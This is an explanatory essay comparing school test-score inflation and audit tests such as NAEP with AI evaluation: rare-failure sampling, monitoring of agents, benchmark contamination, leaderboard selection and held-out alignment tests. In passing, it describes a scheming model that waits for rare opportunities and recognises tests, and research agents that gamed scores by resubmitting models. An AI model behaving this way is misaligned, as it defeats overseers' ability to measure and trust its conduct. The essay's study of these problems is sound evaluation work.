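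WildChat is much less useful for testing agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work than for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Such short conversations can show little about how a model behaves halfway through a long programming job.

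Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. A confident answer looks the same to an outsider whether or not the model had doubts.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked an OpenAI model to pick out anything misaligned. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

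This may mean that everyday chats predict how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case, both methods would be measuring general quality, and neither ranking would provide much evidence about sabotage. They don't know which explanation is right. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Repeating the exercise with a different OpenAI model as judge gave nearly the same order, but that can't rule out such a bias.

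### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose that a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. The chance of finding at least one case in a random sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − *e*^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

The developer would therefore miss it about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations.

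The same arithmetic limits what a sample with no failures can establish. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* conversations is about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. With a million conversations, that limit is three per million, so a service that answered a billion messages a day could still produce about 3,000 failures daily.

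Neither Astra's nor Sol's replays contained any behaviour in the highest severity category, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The replays covered 54,218 tasks per model, so such behaviour could still occur in up to about one task in 18,000.

These limits assume that the grader recognises every failure it sees. If it caught only half, finding none in a sample of a million would rule out only failure rates above six per million, instead of three. New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to detect because nobody has told the grader to look for them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new type only if it occurred at least ten times. Even with 700,000 real conversations, the audit could reliably detect only new types that affected at least about one reply in 35,000.

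Researchers can do better by making failures more common on purpose and then correcting for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this idea to one question at a time. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 tries. The researcher collects answers from a deliberately unsafe model that gives harmful ones half the time. If the unsafe model is 5,000 times as likely as the tested model to produce each harmful answer, each one counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Since half the answers are harmful, the estimated failure rate is half of 1/5,000, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of this size from 500 answers, where simple sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many, but someone still has to choose the question.

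In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search across prompts instead. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, makes variations on them and repeats. If it kept the worst tenth at each of four stages, it would reach behaviour that one in 10,000 of the original prompts would produce. The researchers used it to find excessively long or repetitive replies, with as few as 200 trials. Because the program builds its prompts from fragments of text using a formula, the resulting probabilities don't apply to real users, but they are useful for comparing models on equal terms.

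After release, a developer can also check every interaction instead of a sample. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviews tens of millions of interactions with the company's internal coding agents. A failure that occurs once in 10 million interactions on average would have about an 86% chance of occurring at least once in 20 million. But the failure would already have happened on a real system, and the monitor would still have to recognise it.

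### What old conversations can't contain

Sampling more old conversations doesn't show how a new model will use opportunities the old model never had. If no earlier model could move money between bank accounts, no old conversation shows what a model does with that ability. Users also give a more capable model larger jobs and more freedom, so even a familiar kind of request may come with new opportunities to misbehave.

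Even a small share of new kinds of use can make the true failure rate much higher than a replay of past use predicts, because the replay measures only failures in familiar use. If a model fails once in a million familiar uses, but 1% of future use is of a new kind in which it fails 1% of the time, the true rate is about 101 per million, roughly a hundred times the forecast. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results with successive GPT-5 models are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

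Replaying a single reply is also limited because the conversation up to that point contains the old model's answers, so the new model responds to a situation it might never have created. A new model that gradually persuaded users to give it more access would show little of this in one reply. In early experiments, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts covered fairly ordinary faults.

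The limit is most serious for a schemer, which has nothing to gain from misbehaving when it helps someone with a recipe. If a worthwhile opportunity arises once in 100 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 1% chance of including one. A schemer and a well-behaved model would both almost certainly pass, so passing would barely help to tell them apart. A honeypot can create the opportunity, though the model may recognise that it is a test.

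Developers can also give a new capability to a few people first. OpenAI restricted internal access to Astra at first, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Starting small limits the damage while the developer collects the first records of real use, but it also keeps the sample small. If 10,000 tasks pass without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious failures is below about one in 3,300.

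## Did low-stakes tests expose inflated scores in schools?

OpenAI can check its forecasts against real use, but nobody records how well pupils use mathematics outside school. Researchers therefore usually compare test scores with results from an audit test, which has few consequences attached. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, including one their teachers never prepared them for. If they improve only on the high-stakes test, the gains probably reflect familiarity with that test more than knowledge of mathematics.

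For an audit test, American researchers most often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils in every state.

### A test with nothing to gain from coaching

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that a typical NAEP sample consists of about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, grade and subject. The test normally takes place every two years. Different pupils answer different questions, so together they cover much more of the subject than one pupil could. NAEP publishes results for states and some large urban districts, but not for schools or pupils. A bad result may therefore embarrass a state's officials, but it has no consequences for individual teachers.

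By contrast, almost every pupil in grades 3 to 8 takes state tests every year, pupils mostly answer the same questions, and states use the results to judge schools. Teachers therefore have a good idea of what the questions will look like and a reason to prepare pupils for those questions in particular.

### Kentucky, Texas and New York

In the 1990s, Kentucky's state test was meant to measure much the same skills as NAEP. The Harvard researcher Daniel Koretz said that from 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but slipped slightly on NAEP (Cech, 2008, *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB*).

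The gain on the state's reading test was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. That would move an average pupil ahead of about 77% of the original year group. Pupils are unlikely to have become so much better at reading without any sign of it on another reading test. In mathematics, Kentucky's pupils improved on both tests, but about four times as much on the state's own.

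Texas attracted more attention because its scores had risen so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that gains on the state test were roughly two to six times as large as those on NAEP, depending on the comparison. But some of the progress was probably real, since it also found that Texan fourth-graders had improved significantly more on NAEP mathematics than pupils nationally.

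People disagreed about how much credit Texas deserved. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had already celebrated the state's NAEP gains. Klein and colleagues thought most of those gains were small and similar to gains elsewhere. Their paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. The audit test gave good grounds for doubting the size of the gains on the state's own test, but it didn't settle how well Texan schools were doing.

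New York officials acknowledged in 2009 that state scores had risen faster than NAEP scores. Such openness seems to have been unusual. At a forum covered by Cech, Koretz said that officials had often turned away researchers who wanted to check whether a state's scores were inflated. The few published cases may therefore be unrepresentative. Researchers may have picked states with suspiciously large gains, and states with the most inflated scores may have refused to take part.

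### How large is the gap now?

Broader comparisons find much smaller gaps. Two earlier studies, one of 26 states and one of four, found that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.08 standard deviations over two years. Reardon and colleagues, using data from 2009 to 2024, put the gap at about 0.05, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. They compared changes in state and NAEP scores for the same state, grade and subject, and left out state tests that had changed too much for a fair comparison.

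| Period | Average change, state tests | Average change, NAEP | Gap | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 0.094 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 133 |
| 2011–13 | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.001 | 142 |
| 2013–15 | 0.084 | −0.001 | 0.085 | 26 |
| 2015–17 | 0.033 | −0.007 | 0.040 | 105 |
| 2017–19 | 0.038 | −0.018 | 0.055 | 93 |
| 2019–22 | −0.154 | −0.126 | −0.028 | 122 |
| 2022–24 | 0.050 | −0.002 | 0.052 | 129 |

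In four of these periods, state scores rose while NAEP scores fell slightly. A parent who saw only the state results would have thought schools were improving. If the gap grew by 0.05 standard deviations every two years, it would reach a quarter of a standard deviation in a decade, although states often replace their tests before then.

The gap has varied, though. It vanished in 2011–13, and during the pandemic state scores fell further than NAEP scores. Perhaps schools lost time for test preparation as well as teaching, but this is a guess. The overall estimate of 0.05 leaves out the pandemic period, partly because it spans three years instead of two.

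NAEP has a weakness too, because its two-year trends for states are noisy. reardon and colleagues estimate that real differences account for only 49% of the variation between states' measured trends (a reliability of 0.49), and only 38% since 2015. The rest is noise, mostly because NAEP tests only a sample of pupils, so one state may appear to have improved more than another when it has not.

NAEP is therefore a poor check on one state over two years. Since 2015, the typical error in a state's NAEP trend for one grade and subject has been about 0.046 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap. If a state's scores rise by 0.05 on its own test but stay level on NAEP, the true change on NAEP could easily be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.09, so the state's gain might be entirely real. Most of this noise cancels out across hundreds of comparisons, so the average gap is much more reliable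 than any single gap. Noise also can't explain Kentucky's gap in reading, which was about 16 times the typical error.

State tests are far more precise, since nearly every pupil takes them, and their trends do tend to move with NAEP's. This means that researchers can estimate progress better by using both. For the period since 2015, the figures in *Two Watches* imply roughly this prediction:

predicted NAEP change = −0.008 + 0.22 × (state change − 0.041).

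The two averages are −0.008 for NAEP and 0.041 for state tests, and the factor of 0.22 discounts the part of a state's gain that is specific to its own test. If a state's scores on its own test rose by 0.141, 0.1 more than average, the formula predicts a NAEP gain of only 0.014.

| Way of estimating a state's true NAEP change | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Take the state test at face value | 0.087 |
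| Use the state's NAEP result alone | 0.046 |
| Use the formula above | 0.025 |
| Combine the formula with the state's NAEP result | 0.022 |

An inflated state test can predict a state's true NAEP change better than the state's own NAEP result, in large part because states don't differ very much. Assuming that every state matched the NAEP average would give an error of about 0.032, which is already smaller than the error from relying on each state's noisy NAEP result. Adding the state test reduces the error a little further.

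The formula can't replace NAEP, because the correction comes from past comparisons with it. If NAEP stopped and teachers found new ways to raise state scores, the formula would count some of the extra inflation as learning. When reardon and colleagues predicted NAEP results for periods they had left out of the calculation, the typical error ranged from 0.039 to 0.064. Some of that error was noise in the NAEP results themselves.

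### What else could cause a gap?

The gap between two tests can have several causes at once:

gap = score inflation + learning that the audit test misses + any fall in effort on the audit test + chance.

States choose what to teach, and their tests may cover things that NAEP doesn't. A state English test may include writing, for example, while NAEP's reading test does not. This could be one reason the two tests agree less closely in reading than in mathematics. If pupils have become better writers, the progress shown on the state test is real.

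Shortly after the No Child Left Behind Act, an official panel concluded that any growth on NAEP was enough to confirm growth on a state test. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, object that this treats every feature of the state test as something worth learning. If pupils improve only on multiple-choice questions, the difference between the tests is a sign of inflated scores. The panel's rule would have confirmed Kentucky's gains in mathematics, even though three-quarters of the apparent gain did not appear on NAEP.

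Pupils may also not try hard on a test that doesn't count. The economist Uri Gneezy and colleagues offered some pupils in the United States and Shanghai money for correct answers just before a mathematics test, when it was too late to study. The offer raised scores in the United States but not in Shanghai. Low-stakes tests can therefore underestimate what some pupils know, and by different amounts in different places.

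Koretz and Béguin point out that low effort matters less when researchers compare changes over time. If it lowers pupils' scores by ten points in both years, the measured change is still correct. But if effort on NAEP fell enough over two years to lower scores by 0.05 standard deviations, that alone would produce the average gap, even without any inflation. Effort can also depend on the type of question. Koretz and Béguin mention a trial of high-school questions in which most pupils left the difficult written ones blank.

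Richard Phelps, the most combative critic of this research, argues that people have blamed high stakes for what was really cheating. In the late 1980s, John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, discovered that every state was reporting above-average results on commercial achievement tests for younger pupils. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps points out that all but one of the tests in Cannell's data had no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. But districts often ran them without outside supervision, so staff could look at the questions beforehand, give pupils extra time, reuse the same questions every year and mark the tests themselves.

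Phelps then looked for the causes of inflation in the 20 states with enough data. States that also had a high-stakes test showed about 6.5 percentage points less inflation on their commercial tests, though this difference could be due to chance. The measures of security had no clear effect, which Phelps attributes partly to a survey in which states may have described the security of a different test. Inflation was highest in states with low NAEP scores, but Phelps had calculated inflation by subtracting an adjustment based on NAEP, which tends to produce that pattern by itself. The analysis is therefore weak evidence about both stakes and security.

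The history of these tests is more persuasive than the statistics. It shows that a lack of formal penalties doesn't prevent score inflation, because administrators still wanted the good publicity of high scores and had every opportunity to inflate them. NAEP is safer because outsiders run it and nobody can trace the results to a particular school. Phelps also distinguishes NAEP from these tests, and trusts it enough to judge other tests against it.

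Phelps also attacks an influential 1991 study in which Koretz and colleagues gave 840 pupils a test that their district had stopped using four years earlier. Good mathematics scores on the district's current test did not carry over well to the old one. The researchers never named the district or the tests, so nobody else could repeat the study. Phelps also asks why two different tests should agree at all when teaching may have changed in the meantime. This is a fair objection to small differences, but a large gain that disappears on a similar test isn't much use to parents who want to know whether their children can do mathematics.

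Phelps also argues that coaching hardly works. On average, studies of coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test, found gains of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal part and 0.16 on mathematics, which Phelps calls "virtually nothing". Yet both gains are larger than the 0.05 gap between state tests and NAEP. The comparison is rough because commercial courses differ from classroom teaching, but even weak coaching could account for a gap of that size.

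A gap also doesn't show who caused it. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) describes an analysis of New York's high-school exit exams, which found that graders had raised the scores of 40% of the pupils who had fallen just short of passing. These increases didn't come from teaching or from coaching in test-taking tricks. An audit test might have shown that the scores were too high, but the analysis found the cause by examining the scores closely, and it led to major reforms.

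### Hiding the audit inside the test

NAEP reports state results in reading and mathematics only for grades 4 and 8, and it can't show which schools have inflated scores. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed a self-monitoring assessment, a high-stakes test that includes some unfamiliar audit questions. If pupils do much better on the familiar questions than on the audit questions, their scores may be inflated. Because the audit questions are part of a test that counts, pupils have less reason to give up on them.

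The idea relies on ordinary tests being repetitive. One guide to the Massachusetts state test noted that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who knows only this trick can find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 6 and 8, because 6:8:10 is a multiple of 3:4:5. The same pupil will be stuck if the shorter sides are 4 and 5, since the answer is then about 6.4. The second triangle would make a good audit question, because it tests the same theorem without rewarding the trick.

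Other audit questions cover material that the usual test leaves out. Suppose that algebra and geometry matter equally, but 90% of the marks are for algebra. A school moves lessons from geometry to algebra, and pupils gain ten points in algebra and lose ten in geometry. Their test score changes by

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points,

while their knowledge of the whole subject changes by

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

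The improvement in algebra is real and nobody cheated, but if people take the score as a measure of mathematics, all eight points are inflation. Extra geometry questions would reveal the loss.

Pupils may score lower on audit questions than on familiar ones because the audit questions are harder, so a gap in a single year is weak evidence of inflated scores. Researchers have to check whether the gap grows over time, or whether it is larger in schools under more pressure. If pupils get 70% of the familiar questions and 60% of the audit questions right in the first year, and 80% and 61% three years later, most of the 10-point gain on the familiar questions is suspect.

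Deciding when to add the audit questions is also hard. If the test includes them from the start, researchers know how pupils did before any coaching. But the designers must then guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers have more time to discover the audit questions. If the designers wait a few years, they can read the preparation books and target the tricks teachers actually use.

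By then, however, the scale may have drifted. Test makers repeat some questions from year to year to keep scores comparable. If teachers have coached pupils on those questions, the improved answers look like gains in mathematics, and new audit questions look harder than they are. Late audit questions can still show which schools have the most inflation, but they may miss much of the inflation that has built up across all schools. Koretz and Béguin suggest calibrating the audit questions on pupils in another state who have not been coached for the test, though that would be expensive and those pupils might not try.

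According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011), New York State's education department let researchers test the idea by supplying data and allowing them to try out new test designs. The project received about $1.6 million in federal money. The team tried the method on mathematics tests in three grades, where earlier research had found inflated scores.

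*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that the audit questions worked as expected in many of the trials. The difference between scores on ordinary and audit questions was related to poverty in the school and to whether a pupil had scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before. Schools have most reason to coach these pupils, because a small gain can move them above it. Several other comparisons found nothing. The design tended to underestimate inflation, so a school that passed such an audit couldn't be sure its scores were sound, as the audit questions may only have been too similar to the ordinary ones.

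### Finding inflation without stopping it

Teachers in Kentucky had the same reasons to coach their pupils after the NAEP results came out as before. NAEP results can show that a state's scores are misleading, but the state still judges schools by its own test. Three decades later, state scores are still rising faster than NAEP scores, although the gap is smaller than earlier studies found. Koretz wanted federal law to require independent evaluations of state testing programmes, so that somebody would have a reason to look for gaming. Lowering the stakes would be a more direct remedy, but an official quoted by Cech warned that accountability without consequences would exist "in name only".

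Penalties for failing an audit would make schools and states take it seriously, but would also give them a reason to prepare for it. The audit questions in a self-monitoring test are especially easy to prepare for, because teachers can learn to recognise them unless the test makers keep writing new ones. NAEP would be harder to game, because teachers can't know which pupils will get which questions. But if federal money depended on it, states could still rewrite their curricula around its content or find reasons to excuse their weakest pupils from taking it. Hidden test sets for AI carry a similar risk, because developers who have a trustworthy score will want to base decisions on it.

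## Do held-out tests keep AI scores honest?

The closest equivalent to NAEP in AI is a held-out test. If a model does much better on a public test than on a held-out test of the same skill, its public score is suspect for the same reason as Kentucky's reading scores. Unlike NAEP, which works even if teachers know what is on it, a held-out test has to stay secret.

### Three ways a test leaks

The most obvious leak occurs when a test's questions and answers end up in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model must write a fix that passes hidden checks. The original fixes are on the public internet, where AI developers collect much of their training data.

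OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Given only a task's ID, Google's model reproduced details of the problem and the fix, including line numbers.

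Such memories can raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description never explicitly asked for. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from a later version of the software.

A test's scores can also reveal its answers. If a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions reported only the total score, a developer could change one answer at a time and see whether the total rose or fell. After about 100 attempts, the developer would know every answer. Nobody builds a model this way, but repeatedly adjusting a model based on its test scores has a similar but weaker effect.

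Finally, training on similar tasks can teach a model the style of a test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using conversations from LMArena's leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They trained versions of a model on equal amounts of material and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. The version trained without any Chatbot Arena material won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, while the version trained on 70% won 49.9%. Results on other tasks improved very little.

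Secrecy can prevent the first kind of leak if the questions were secret from the start. It doesn't stop developers from tuning to the score unless someone also limits how often they see it. It also does little to stop them from tuning to the style of the questions once that style is known.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 tests and found no clear difference between public and private ones in how closely the top models' scores bunch together. This is weak evidence against keeping tests private, because only four of the tests were private and scores also bunch together when all the leading models have really mastered a task.

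### Public tests and their fresh twins

The cleanest way to measure leakage is to write a new test that closely matches the old one, give both to the same model, and calculate

gap = score on the public test − score on the new test.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, with their scores on a new set written to match it. People wrote the new problems without help from AI, and the researchers kept 1,205 that matched the old ones in difficulty and in the size of the answers. When other people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. So if a model did worse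 on the new set, harder problems were unlikely to be the reason.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, but the best models of the time showed almost no gap. Even models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation, though the relationship was only moderate.

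Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had also seen the old questions but could answer them without relying on memory. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. A small gap is therefore good evidence that a model has the skill, but not that its training data were clean.

In programming, the gaps are larger and harder to interpret. In 2025, Liang and colleagues compared models' performance on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, with their performance on tasks from outside it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that models did roughly three times as well on the public test overall, and six times as well at finding the file that needed changing. But *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that people picked the Verified tasks for their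 clear descriptions. The two sets may also have differed in the complexity of the fixes, so memory of the public tasks may account for only some of the advantage.

The data company Scale AI designed a successor meant to resist leaks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks, divided into a public set, a hidden set, and a set from the private code of 18 start-ups. Scale AI published the first two comparisons below. The third comes from Morph, a software vendor that republishes Scale's results.

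| Model | Public tasks solved | Private start-up tasks solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

With only 276 private tasks, chance could explain the smallest gap but probably not the other two. Leaks aren't necessarily the cause of those two, because a start-up's private code may be harder to work with than a well-known open-source project. When OpenAI tested whether models had memorized the public tasks, it found much less memorization than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. A fair comparison would need private and public tasks of the same difficulty.

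The best score on the test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended the test in February 2026, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were faulty. Human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%. In 9.4% of tasks, the main fault they found was checks so weak that they could pass incomplete work. Most of the remaining faults would make the checks reject good work.

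So even a perfect programmer might fail about a quarter of the tasks, yet the best model failed fewer than a fifth. It must have passed some of the unfair ones. It may have guessed what the checks required from the surrounding code, or memorized solutions during training.

AI agents can also find answers during a test. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* examined nine test set-ups covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. It assessed separately whether the answers had been available for training and whether an agent could reach them during the test. Many of the tests were vulnerable, but there were fewer confirmed leaks. Evidence that a model could have cheated is therefore not enough to work out how many points to take off its score.

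Test designers can avoid both problems by having experts invent tasks that have never been online. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) does this for programming, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, and checks them for similarity to 93 public datasets.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena's users ask new questions every day, so memorising old ones should be of limited use. A developer can still get a misleading score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard let a few companies do this privately. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

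Suppose that a company enters several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Each measured score is off by a random amount, typically about 10 points, because only so many people vote. If the company publishes the highest score, this is what readers will see on average:

| Copies tested | Published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |

The model is no better in the last row than in the first. To see whether this happens in practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

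When the versions differ in quality, picking the highest-scoring one does find a better model, but its score overstates the improvement. If the versions' true scores also vary by about 10 points, the highest scorer of 27 will on average score about 28 points above the typical version, and about half of that gap will be luck. A second round of voting on the winner alone would remove most of the luck, as long as the company had to publish the second score whatever it was.

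Singh and colleagues propose that the leaderboard publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard and would benefit from these rules, but the experiment with identical copies still supports the proposal.

### Who can keep a secret test?

Keeping a test held out can be awkward when an AI developer has paid for it. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote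 the problems had not known of it.

In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, staff who can see a test may be influenced by it when choosing other training data.

The withheld problems allow a partial check. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions OpenAI has, they should do better on those problems than on the withheld ones. The results below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

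| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

In Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Perhaps those 20 problems are easier. Testing another company's models on both groups would help to settle this, since they should also score higher on those 20 if they are easier. In Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems that OpenAI had seen, as a leak would produce, but with so few withheld problems the true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to 25 points. The table gives no good reason to think that OpenAI broke its promise, but it couldn't detect a modest advantage.

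OpenAI has the questions for the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3, but not the solutions. This safeguard is limited, because a company with enough mathematicians, or a good enough model, could work out many of the answers itself.

Even an independent owner has to reveal a test's questions to developers, because most leading models run only on their developers' servers and testers must send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues sent theirs, assuming that developers don't usually train on questions received this way. They also held back a few finished problems. If a later model did much better on the problems they had sent than on the ones they had held back, they would have reason to suspect a leak.

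Chatbot Arena has the same problem on a larger scale. Companies that host their own models receive every question users ask those models, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers can request only 20% of theirs.

Testers have more control when a developer publishes a model's weights, because they can run the model without using the developer's servers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions that Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers for data security. Epoch still shared its questions with an outside company, but not with DeepSeek, which had the most to gain from them.

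Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, more than a year after companies had begun to quote scores on them. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were nearly as bad, but because they were public, OpenAI could examine them and publish what it found. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of its error and leak checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The owner of a secret test could do most of this without revealing the questions, though readers would have to trust the owner's checks.

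### When the hidden test is about conduct

A hidden mathematics question still works if the model knows it is from a test, because knowing this doesn't help the model solve it. But a model may need only to recognize an honesty test to pass it. Keeping the exact questions secret doesn't hide their type, and GPT-5.2 could identify almost all traditional tests as tests. So it matters a great deal whether a model that learns to behave well on some tests also behaves well on different kinds of tests.

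Some of the best evidence on held-out tests comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents try to train ten faults out of small models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and giving in to prompts designed to get around safeguards. The agents tried many training methods, each scored on three to five public tests of the fault. They knew the names of these tests but couldn't see the questions. The researchers also held back another test, which they never mentioned to the agents and which the operating system blocked the agents from reaching.

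For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieved:

share = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have achieved half of the possible improvement, a share of 0.5. The researchers combined the shares using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 0.6 on two tests and nothing on a third therefore got zero overall, instead of the 0.4 an ordinary average would give. This meant an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

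For all ten faults, the method with the highest score also improved the model's behaviour on the withheld test. The chosen methods worked on larger models too, and nearly all reduced misbehaviour in conversations generated by Petri, the automated auditing tool. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests, which looks a lot like what happens when teachers drill pupils for one exam.

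The withheld test also guarded against luck. Each winning method was the best of about 150, so its score on the tests the agents had worked on was probably too high, much like the best of 27 scores on Chatbot Arena. Some agents tried to exploit luck by resubmitting the same model for another chance at a higher score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved this kind of resubmission.

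These results are encouraging, but the models may only have become better at recognising tests, because the withheld measures were also tests. That seems less likely for small models after half an hour of training than for a leading model. In separate experiments with larger models, the researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. They didn't measure behaviour in real use or check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

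In one of those experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on Petri, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's Petri score, so the 65% lacks a held-out score's protection against gaming.

A withheld test can also miss damage that training causes in situations similar to the training examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained four small models on examples of good behaviour and found that they behaved worse in related situations. One model, for example, misbehaved in 31.2% of privacy tests after training on privacy, compared with 13% after training on safety. The harm was mostly confined to the subject of the training, so a general test of good behaviour could easily miss it. Developers need some withheld tests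 that resemble the training material and some that don't.

Developers' rules for keeping tests out of training mostly cover a test's exact questions. OpenAI says models must never train on problems and solutions later used to evaluate them. It advises people who publish tests to password-protect them, and developers to filter out files containing a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks a test. Many developers also remove training material that shares long runs of words with a test.

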